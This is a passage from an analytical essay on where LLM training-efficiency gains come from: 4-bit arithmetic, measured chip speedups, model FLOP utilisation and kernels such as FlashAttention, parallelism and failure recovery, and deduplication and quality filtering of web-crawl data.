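- **Spreading out large values.** One unusually large number forces a large multiplier on its group and wipes out the small ones. NVIDIA multiplies some of the matrices by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all plus or minus the same number, with some signs flipped at random. A group with one 16 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of 4 or −4. Applying the transform to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the product unchanged.
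- **Random rounding.** Ordinary rounding always turns 2.2 into 2, and over many steps such errors can add up in one direction. Stochastic rounding gives 2 with a probability of 80% and 3 with a probability of 20%, so the average is right. NVIDIA uses it only for gradients, because elsewhere the added noise does more harm than good.
- **Consistent weights.** Training reads each weight matrix by rows in the forward pass and by columns in the backward pass. With different groupings, a weight could round to two different values, and the gradient would belong to a slightly different model. NVIDIA groups weights in 16 × 16 squares, which are the same in both directions.
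- **Exceptions.** About 15% of the layers that would otherwise use 4 bits, mostly near the end of the network, stay at 16 bits. Attention also keeps its higher precision, as do the master copies of the weights.

In NVIDIA's experiments, removing any of the first three made training worse. Training broke down when all the linear layers, which do most of the multiplying, used 4 bits.

### Tests at full scale

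NVIDIA tested the full recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and trained an 8-bit version for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better on mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and worse on code (56.7% against 59.5%), a gap NVIDIA suspects is partly noise. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% above the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% above it by the end.

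Later tests, some on much larger models, found smaller gaps in loss. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several recipes. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe a family of mixture-of-experts models, in which only the "active" parameters process a given token.

| Test | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
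|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit | slightly above 1.5% at the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | 16-bit | below 0.81% |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8 billion active | 1 trillion | 16-bit | below 0.6% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | 16-bit segments | below 0.4% on average |

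For the last row, NVIDIA copied the 550-billion-parameter model at three points in the run, continued each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. A model trained in 16 bits from the start might have been further ahead, but NVIDIA did not train one. The run also became unstable at one stage, and switching to 16 bits didn't fix that.

With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, closing a 1.5% gap in loss takes about 35% more compute, and closing a 0.4% gap takes about 8% more. NVIDIA measured the extra training needed directly, in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model. MXFP4 ended with a loss about one percentage point further from the 16-bit baseline than NVFP4 did, and needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

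An analyst who matches models on loss should therefore subtract a good part of the speedup in the 2025 test and much less in the 2026 test, but would subtract almost nothing if matching them on benchmark scores. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA switched from 4 bits to 8 late in training, and the loss improved but the task scores did not.

Short experiments don't reliably show whether a recipe will work. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker ones often looked better at first. Even their best recipe failed on the 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used 4 bits.

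The speedup in practice can also be much smaller than the ratio of peak speeds. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 made training a small model about 20% faster than 16-bit arithmetic did, although Blackwell's 4-bit peak is at least four times its 16-bit peak. Making only about 22% of the original running time four times faster, with the rest unchanged, would give the same 20% speedup. Going from 16 bits to 8 gives a larger speedup relative to the peak ratio. Patel and Nishball's utilisation figures for Llama 3 405B on H100s, 54% at 16 bits and 43% at 8, imply a speedup of 1.6× where the peak doubles.

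### Measured speedups between generations

MLPerf Training, a contest run by the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closest to a fair test of whole systems. Entrants train a specified model to a specified quality and report the time, so a number format that slows learning loses some of its advantage. The following results from NVIDIA are for Llama 3.1 405B on 512 chips, relative to H100s using 8-bit arithmetic. The peak ratios are calculated from the chip table.

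| System | Round | Peak ratio | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, 8-bit | June 2025 | 2.5× | 2.2× |
| GB200, 4-bit, newer software | November 2025 | 5× | 3.2× |
| GB300, 4-bit, newer software | November 2025 | 7.5× | 4.2× |

At equal precision, the GB200s trained 2.2× as fast as the H100s, compared with the 2.5× implied by their specifications. NVIDIA reports that training took 269 minutes on the H100s and 121 on the GB200s, which reached up to 1,960 TFLOP/s each, or 39% of their peak. The times imply that the H100s reached about 44% of theirs, and this difference explains the smaller speedup.

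The shortfall is much larger at 4 bits. Attention, the exempted layers, memory-bound steps and communication don't get the extra speed. Converting numbers to 4 bits also adds work, including an extra pass through memory to find the largest value in each matrix. As the matrix multiplications get faster, all of this takes a larger share of the time.

A newer chip can be faster for reasons other than doing more arithmetic per second. NVIDIA attributes GB300's lead over GB200 in the June 2026 round to more memory and a larger power budget. With more memory, the chips can keep intermediate results instead of recalculating them, and developers can split the model among fewer chips.

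MLPerf's short runs limit its value as a test of 4-bit training. At 1,960 TFLOP/s per chip, 512 chips training Llama 3.1 405B process only about 3 billion tokens in 121 minutes, far too few to reveal the late-training problems that Agrusa and colleagues describe. NVIDIA also switched to 8 bits for the last few steps of its 4-bit entries to improve accuracy.

### Reading a vendor's "times faster"

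In November 2025 NVIDIA announced a record training time of 10 minutes on the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark, 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell entry in the previous round. Both entries used the same generation of chip, so better chips contributed nothing. Doubling the number of chips from 2,560 to 5,120 made training 1.9 times as fast. Most of the rest came from a 42% gain per chip due to 4-bit arithmetic and better software. The choice of baseline also raised the 2.7 figure, since the new record was only 2.1 times as fast as the previous round's best time on any NVIDIA system, 20.8 minutes.

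The next record, set in June 2026, was 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s. The run took 29% less time than the previous record but used 60% more chips, so total chip-minutes rose 13%.

Google's speed comparison between TPU 8t and the older Ironwood chip mixes 4-bit and 8-bit figures. i-SCOOP repeats the company's claim that a pod (a large group of linked chips) of TPU 8t has 2.8 times the 4-bit speed of an Ironwood pod, 121 exaflops compared with 42.5. But *Google TPUs Series* lists 42.5 exaflops as Ironwood's 8-bit peak. If TPU 8t runs 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit speed, as GB200 does, the gain at equal precision is about 1.4 times. The TPU 8t pod also has 4% more chips, so the gain per chip is slightly smaller.

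NVIDIA projects that a developer could train a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters using a quarter as many chips with Rubin as with GB200. Rubin's peak throughput is only 3.5× that of GB200 at equal precision, so NVIDIA must be assuming either higher utilisation or a different number format. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists training results from June 2026, but they include no Rubin entry.

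Dividing a new chip's speedup by its relative cost gives the gain in training per dollar. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, and SemiAnalysis's hourly costs for July 2026 give the same ratio ($1.86 for the GB200 and $1.17 for the H100). The measured 2.2× speedup at 8 bits therefore gives 1.4 times as much training per dollar. With 4-bit arithmetic and newer software, the speedup is 3.2× and the gain per dollar is 2.0×, close to the 1.9× that NVIDIA calculates from rental prices.

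Those ratios apply when both systems run without interruption. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball reported that unreliable links inside the GB200 racks were still a serious problem, and that nobody had yet completed a large training run on them. A two-hour contest entry doesn't measure the cost of breakdowns over several months.

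## What kernels and higher utilisation contribute

NVIDIA's 8-bit GB200 entries in MLPerf did useful arithmetic at 39% of the chips' peak speed, and large training runs often do worse. Software that raises this share lets the same chips train a model faster and for less money.

### Measuring utilisation

As a formula, model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip)

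The FLOP per token come to roughly six times the number of parameters, or six times the active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model.

The AI company Reflection gives enough figures in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) to work out the MFU of a whole run. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 20.2 days on 6,144 GB300 chips, excluding 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. Reflection puts each chip's 16-bit peak at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, the cluster could have done 2.41 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, so the MFU was about 14%.

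Reflection reports 21% for steady running and 18% as an average over all the steps it ran. The average is lower because the software took a while to get back to full speed after each restart. Neither figure includes the time when the run was down, or the work it lost and had to repeat. Goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that ended up in the final model, accounts for both. Beam's goodput was 77%, and 77% of 18% is 14%, which matches the calculation from tokens and days.

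Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all the arithmetic the chips execute, including some that the model doesn't strictly need, most of which is recomputation. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and when these don't fit in memory, the software discards them and recalculates them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from about 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token.

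A change can speed up training without raising HFU. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes how to recompute only the parts of attention that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic, and how to spread some of the other stored results over more chips. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, this cut the time per step from 94.4 to 71.5 seconds, with MFU at 56.3% and HFU at 57.0% after the change. The step times imply that MFU was about 43% before the change, while HFU was already about 57% because a quarter of the chips' arithmetic was repeated work.

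The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display is even less informative. It can stay high while the chip mostly waits for memory and MFU falls, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out.

Even MFU figures can be hard to compare, because developers count operations differently. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports two MFUs for the same run, 43.7% and 38.9%. The higher figure counts the full table of comparisons between tokens, while the lower one counts only the half that a language model uses, because no token is compared with later ones. Both figures are relative to the chip's 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Relative to the 8-bit peak, they would be about half as large.

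A chip may also be unable to reach its advertised peak. In *LLMQ* (2025), a single large matrix multiplication reached only three quarters of the official peak on NVIDIA's L40S, but slightly exceeded the official peaks of two consumer chips.

### Arithmetic or memory traffic

The roofline model gives the highest speed at which a chip can run an operation:

speed ≤ the smaller of (peak FLOP per second) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte moved)

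The limit rises in a straight line when plotted against FLOP per byte, then goes flat, like a roof. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers, it flattens at roughly 300 FLOP per byte. Large matrix multiplications are well above that value. Doubling every number in a list takes one FLOP for each two bytes read and two bytes written, or 0.25 FLOP per byte. An H100 therefore cannot do it at more than 0.85 TFLOP/s, less than a thousandth of its peak.

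Such a step runs faster if it moves less data. Suppose a model applies three steps in a row to the same list of numbers. Three separate kernels each read and write every number, moving 12 bytes per number in total. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps while it is on the chip, and writes the result, moving only 4 bytes. The fused kernel does the same arithmetic but runs about three times as fast. Reflection used a compiler to fuse many of Beam's small operations this way.

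### FlashAttention

Attention, the step where a model compares tokens with one another, has gained more from this idea than any other part of the transformer. For a text of n tokens, each attention head computes an n × n table of scores. It then applies softmax, which turns each row into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average information from the other tokens.

With 8,192 tokens, the table of scores has 67 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes at 16 bits. A plain implementation writes the scores to memory, reads them back, writes the weights and reads those back, which moves about 537 megabytes. If each token's vectors have 128 numbers, the computation takes 34 billion FLOP, or about 64 FLOP per byte moved. By the roofline, an H100 can reach at most about a fifth of its peak on this computation. Yet the inputs and final output take up only about 8 megabytes.

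FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, cuts the table into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory and finishes with each tile before moving on, so it never writes the table to main memory. Softmax complicates this because every weight depends on a sum over the whole row, so FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum and corrects them as new tiles come in.

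If a row has scores 1, 2 and 3, and the first tile holds 1 and 2, the maximum so far is 2 and the sum is e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 1.368. The next tile holds 3, which becomes the new maximum. The kernel multiplies the old sum by e⁻¹, giving 0.503, and adds e⁰ = 1 for the new score. The total, 1.503, is the same as the sum calculated over the whole row at once. The kernel rescales the partly finished output in the same way, so the result equals that of ordinary attention apart from rounding.

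According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the first version ran two to three times as fast as standard attention in PyTorch, a widely used software library, even though it did more arithmetic. The extra arithmetic comes from recalculating the scores in the backward pass instead of storing them.

New chips keep moving the bottleneck. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) analyses a typical tile on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, where the matrix multiplications and the exponentials that softmax needs each take 1,024 clock cycles. On the H100, which multiplies matrices half as fast per cycle but computes exponentials at the same rate, the figures would be 2,048 and 1,024. A kernel that does the two jobs one after the other therefore goes from 3,072 cycles on the H100 to 2,048 on Blackwell, a gain of 1.5×, while a kernel that does both at once gets the full 2×.

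FlashAttention-4 works on two tiles at a time, computing softmax for one while the matrix units process the other. It also computes some of the exponentials with polynomials on the chip's general arithmetic units, and skips unneeded corrections to the running maximum. On a B200, a Blackwell chip, it reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP/s, 71% of the 16-bit peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library at the time, but newer versions of the library have adopted many of the same techniques and caught up.

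Half a year later, the kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) was 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4 on the same chip. For the causal attention that language models use, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the kernel was 8.0% faster in the backward pass and 1.5% slower in the forward pass.

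### Splitting a model over thousands of chips

A large model must be divided among many chips, and each way of dividing it makes the chips wait for one another at different moments. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined three methods to train Llama 3.1 405B. Groups of 8 chips shared each matrix (tensor parallelism). Sixteen such groups formed a chain, each holding a different set of layers (pipeline parallelism), and 128 copies of the chain trained on different text (data parallelism), for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. Chips that share a matrix must exchange results within every layer, so Meta kept each group of 8 inside one server, where the links are fastest.

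Good software overlaps this traffic with computation. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance's system fetches the parameters for the next block of layers while still computing the current one. The system also splits large matrix multiplications into pieces, so that a chip can exchange data for one piece while calculating another. This overlap added 6.2 percentage points to MFU in ByteDance's tests.

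Pipelines have a different problem. The last group in the chain has nothing to do until the first pieces of a batch reach it, and the first group runs out of work before the last has finished. The relative size of this idle "bubble" is

idle time / computing time = (groups in the chain − 1) / (slices per chip × pieces per batch)

where the slices are separate blocks of layers on the same chip. DeepSeek-V3's bubble took 2.06 seconds out of each 19.9-second step, so even a perfect schedule would have made training only about 12% faster.

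The formula shows why adding chips tends to lower utilisation. Very large batches may make the model learn less well, so a developer can't keep enlarging the batch as chips are added, and each copy of the model gets fewer pieces. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, the sequences per copy fell from 32 to 16 and MFU fell from 43% to 41%. Assuming eight slices per chip and one sequence per piece, the bubble would grow from 5.9% to 11.7% of computing time, which is enough to account for the drop in MFU.

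ByteDance also measured lower MFU when it spread a model over more chips. MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2% for a 175-billion-parameter model, and *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports a fall from 32.5% to 27.9% for a mixture-of-experts model.

### Recovering from failures

The chips in a training run work in lockstep, so one broken chip can stop all of them. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, about one every three hours, and traced 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. After each interruption, the run has to go back to its last saved state. Slow chips can be worse than failed ones, because they hold up thousands of others and are harder to find.

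Developers have become much better at avoiding lost time during training runs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes an early run that took about 57 days, when its MFU implied about 25. Meta kept its chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

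Beam's training run suggests that a newer team on newer chips may have to relearn some of this. The run recovered from 103 interruptions. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but took about another half hour to get back to 90% of its normal speed. For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection relaunched the run with fixes to its alerts, its schedule for saving the model and its detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which gave the same chips 1.26 times as much useful training time per day.

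### Why fast kernels speed up a run so little

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole run speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a kernel takes 30% of a training run's time, making it three times as fast speeds up the whole run by a factor of 1 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25. Even an infinitely fast kernel would give only 1.43×. After the first speedup, the kernel takes only 12.5% of the shorter run, so making it three times as fast again adds just 9%.

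In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and refine programs, had made an important matrix multiplication kernel for its Gemini models 23% faster, and that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time. One percent of a frontier training run is still a lot of money, and a small team has few cheaper ways to save it.

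Later work on AI-written kernels shows the same shrinkage, though in running models rather than training them. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents rewrite kernels for 11 models, then put the new kernels back into the complete models. Speedups of 1.6× to 6.6× on individual kernels made a whole model at most 1.25× faster. Only a fifth of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes, and the agent that did best on isolated kernels was not the best in complete models. Training should be at least as demanding, since it needs correct gradients as well as correct outputs.

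Agents also still benefit from expert help. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a kernel-writing contest on B200 chips, in which agents wrote better kernels with directions from human experts than on their own.

Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part of a run leaves the rest unchanged, which isn't always true. Reflection found that a minor kernel, which rescales a layer's outputs, was occupying so many of the chip's processors that the communication kernels couldn't run alongside it. Replacing it with another existing kernel cut the time per step by 10%, partly because communication no longer had to wait.

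### The published record

Older figures need correcting before they can go in the same table. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported 52% of peak on 3,072 chips. But *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes its training-time formula as using 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so the 52% appears to include recomputation. Excluding it gives an MFU of about 39%. The 2023 paper also calculates 49% for the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues reported 46% for Google's PaLM in *PaLM* (2022), and the figure for Llama 4 Behemoth is calculated from the 390 TFLOP/s per chip that Meta announced in 2025.

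| Run | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 1 trillion parameters | 2021 | 3,072 A100 | about 39% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 49% |
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 2024 | 12,288 A100-generation GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 41% (38% on long texts) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 39% or 44% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | about 32,000 GPUs | 39% |
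| MegaScale-MoE, 352 billion parameters | 2025 | various numbers | 28% to 32% |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% steady, 18% average |

Utilisation shows no upward trend in these runs, and the latest entries are the lowest. This is partly because developers of mixture-of-experts models such as Beam accept lower utilisation in exchange for a larger compute-equivalent gain. Beam's steady speed works out at about 470 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic per chip, against 400 for Llama 3.1 on H100s, although the peak speeds that the two developers used imply that Beam's newer chip should have been more than twice as fast. The entries cover only runs that developers chose to describe, and the leading closed laboratories are mostly missing.

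### A ceiling, or running to stand still

Higher utilisation appears to have little to offer. It can't pass 100%, so a developer at 40% has at most a factor of 2.5 left to gain, and can gain it only once. The practical limit is lower, because one of the most carefully tuned attention kernels reaches only 71%, even before any communication between chips. Going from 40% to 60% would be a 1.5× gain. At their long-run rate, chips improve by that much in less than two years, and they continue to improve after that.

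*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, accepts the ceiling but argues that utilisation has also stayed flat because it takes constant work to maintain as chips get faster and clusters grow. There is good evidence for this. FlashAttention-3, written for the H100 generation, doesn't run on a B200. The tile calculation shows that a chip with twice the arithmetic speed may deliver 1.5× or 2×, depending on the kernel, and the results from Meta and ByteDance show that utilisation falls whenever a developer adds chips without changing the batch size.

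Between 2021 and 2026, the utilisation term in the cost identity hardly grew in the published runs, so it explains almost none of the fall in training costs. Kernel work still mattered, because without it developers would have received only part of the speed they paid for in each new chip. An analyst who counts the full growth in peak speed and then credits kernel work with a separate gain counts the same improvement twice.

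Comparing runs on the same type of chip helps isolate what software adds. The change to recomputation raised throughput by about 30% on the same A100s. MegaScale achieved 1.34 times the MFU of the Megatron-LM software available at the time, partly through changes to the model and its training method. MegaScale-MoE achieved 1.74 to 1.79 times Megatron-LM's throughput. MFU on A100-generation chips rose from about 39% in 2021 to 55% in 2024, on four times as many chips. That is a factor of 1.4, or 12% a year, though the two models were different.

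The essay's guess is that the gain on a fixed setup could be as large as 20× over a careless first version, and perhaps 3× over one that developers have already tuned for months. The measured gains are smaller than either guess, as expected when the starting point is a well-made system such as Megatron-LM. Much of the gain is also temporary, because developers have to rewrite some kernels when they move to the next generation of chips.

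## What deduplication and filtering contribute

Unlike faster kernels, cleaner text reduces the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model, because training on less junk and fewer duplicates lets the model reach a given level of ability with fewer tokens. In the best-controlled open experiments, an effective quality filter cuts the compute needed to reach a given average benchmark score by a factor of about 2 to 5, depending heavily on the benchmarks and the size of the training run.

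### From web crawl to training set

Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates back to 2007. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted the text of everything the archive had collected before 2023 and got 240 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline, the dataset built from this text, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the total.

The first step is to separate a page's text from its code, menus and adverts. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but they keep much of this clutter. Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on text from different extraction programs and compared the models' "Core" scores, which average results on 22 tasks and are scaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on text from two thorough extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5, while the model trained on the ready-made files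 scored 20.7.

Developers then discard pages that are in the wrong language, come from blocked sites or fail simple rules. They also remove duplicates, use a trained classifier to pick the best of what remains, and mix in other sources such as code, though the order of these steps varies. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They had 36 trillion tokens left after the first rules, 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion after further rules, which became FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, has 1.3 trillion tokens.

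### Finding copies

The simplest method removes pages that are identical character for character, but it misses the many copies on the web that differ in a date or a place name. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, also search for repeated passages. Their program removes any run of at least 50 tokens that also occurs elsewhere. Comparing every pair of positions in the dataset would take far too long, so the program takes the text from each position to the end, called a suffix, and sorts the suffixes alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Sorting puts repeats next to each other, so "ana" and "anana" are neighbours because "ana" occurs twice in the word. In C4, a widely used web dataset, Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 61,000 times.

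MinHash finds whole pages that are nearly the same. Suppose one page reads "cheap flights to Rome leave every day in May" and another is identical except that it ends in "June". Each page contains seven runs of three consecutive words. The pages share six of them, and there are eight different runs in total, so

overlap = shared runs / all different runs = 6/8 = 0.75

To estimate the overlap quickly, the program uses a hash function to give each run a fixed, random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number for each page. Each of the eight runs is equally likely to have the smallest number across both pages. The pages have the same minimum only if that run is one of the six they share, so they match with a probability of 6/8. With 112 different hash functions, the pages should match on about 84.

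Penedo and colleagues use runs of five words and divide their 112 hash functions into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight minimums agree in at least one group. For an overlap of s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The two flight pages, with an overlap of 0.75, would have a 77% chance of counting as duplicates. The chance is 5% at an overlap of 0.5 and more than 99.9% at 0.9. The program can find matching groups by sorting them, so it doesn't need to compare every pair of pages.

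Neither method detects a translation or a thorough paraphrase. Matching by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns each page into a list of numbers so that pages with similar content get similar lists. This didn't help when Li and colleagues tried it on training data for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, as the Core score went from 27.5 to 27.1.

It may matter more for larger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the parameter changes that a text and its translation would cause during training. In weak models the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated texts, but in strong models they were clearly similar. Kazdan and colleagues estimate how many independent examples n pages are worth when they contain only K different meanings:

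effective examples ≈ n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1)/K)

ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly the model learns from two versions of the same content. A billion pages that share 100 million meanings between them would be equivalent to 500 million examples for a model with ρ = 0.1, but 100 million for one with ρ = 0.9.

Kazdan and colleagues also trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on limited pools of text and found that the loss penalty grew with compute. But those pools contained exact repeats, which they consider a worst case. Nobody has yet shown directly that removing paraphrases makes a large model cheaper to train.

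### What removing copies saves

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models for about two passes over C4 and over deduplicated versions of it. Removing repeated passages shrank the dataset by about 7%, and the resulting model predicted other text, such as Wikipedia articles, at least as well. Two passes over the smaller dataset take about 7% less compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.08×. Deduplication had a much larger effect on memorisation. After one pass, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original C4 belonged to long passages copied from its training data, compared with less than 0.2% for the models trained on deduplicated data.

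Removing more duplicates doesn't always produce a better model. Penedo and colleagues first ran MinHash across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest and deleting from each older one whatever a newer one already contained. This left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of them scored little better than one trained without deduplication. They then took a 2013 snapshot that had lost about 90% of its text and trained one model on the remaining text and another on the deleted text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and reappear in later crawls, while much of what appears only once is adverts and lists of keywords.

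Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and raised scores to the level of RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies. The successor dataset, described in *FineWeb2* (2025), is deduplicated and then repeats some pages according to how often they originally occurred. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference.

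### Rules, classifiers and the meaning of quality

A rule tests something a program can count, such as the share of repeated lines. To find rules, Penedo and colleagues compared the better and worse versions of the 2013 snapshot on more than 50 statistics, which gave them 16 candidate rules. They tested these in training runs of 28 billion tokens and kept three, one of which drops pages where at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

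Filtering rules can remove good text along with the bad. C4 excludes any page containing a curly bracket, which removes a lot of program code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection divided Beam's web pages by domain before filtering and used separate pipelines for English prose, science, mathematics and code.

The examples used to train a quality classifier determine what it counts as "quality". Li and colleagues trained fastText, a simple program that scores a text by its words and word pairs, to tell a set of good examples from random web pages. They then kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. Each of the following runs trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, and only the good examples changed between runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing gives 25%.

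| Good examples | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-and-answer data plus popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Li and colleagues chose the first set because of its benchmark results. Human ratings of quality were poor predictors of which pages would help a model.

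The FineWeb-Edu classifier defines quality as educational value. Llama 3 70B, a large language model, rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on this measure, with a focus on school-level knowledge, and the much smaller classifier was trained to predict those ratings. Compared with FineWeb, the resulting dataset has proportionally more text about education and history and less about business, entertainment and travel.

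The two classifiers select very different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that, of the documents in one Common Crawl snapshot that at least one classifier rated as good, only 10% were rated as good by both. The paper therefore scores each page with three classifiers and uses the highest score. In its test, this rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 8% for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 11% for the DCLM one, and models trained on the larger selection scored slightly better on average.

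### Mixing and rephrasing

Adding curated sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers helps most when the web text is poor. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with such sources, the Core score rose by 2.2 points with C4 and 1.4 with RefinedWeb, but fell by 1.2 with DCLM-Baseline.

Rephrasing uses a language model to rewrite existing pages. Su and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model clean up poor pages and turn good ones into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. In a test with 8-billion-parameter models, rewriting the poor pages raised the average score on ten tasks from 52.5 to 54.0. Replacing four of eight repetitions of the good pages with rewritten versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. Su and colleagues did not check the rewritten text for factual errors. The method is close to distillation because the text passes through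 another model.

### Reading the horizontal distance

To measure a data change as a compute-equivalent gain, researchers train identical models on the original and changed datasets at several compute budgets and plot the scores against compute. They then choose a score and read off how much compute it takes to reach it with each dataset. The gain is the ratio of those two amounts, which appears as the horizontal distance between the curves when the compute axis is logarithmic.

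Four of Li and colleagues' runs with 7-billion-parameter models show how this works:

| Training tokens | FineWeb-Edu: Core / MMLU | DCLM-Baseline: Core / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 trillion | 38.7 / 26.3% | 44.1 / 38.3% |
| 0.28 trillion | 41.9 / 37.3% | 48.9 / 50.8% |

With half the compute, the DCLM-Baseline model beats the FineWeb-Edu model on both measures, so the gain is more than 2×.

A difference in scores at a single compute budget can't be converted into a compute saving without knowing how quickly scores rise with compute. For example, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, and the model trained on their best web text scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained on DCLM-Baseline. Li and colleagues' models gained about 4 points per doubling of compute between 0.28 and 2.6 trillion tokens. At that rate, a 5.6-point gain would take about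 2.6 times as much compute, but this is only a rough guide because the rate comes from a different training setup.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so cutting tokens reduces compute by the same factor only if the model size stays the same. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, came close to the performance of Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. It used 5.8 times fewer tokens but 6.6 times less compute, because it is also slightly smaller.

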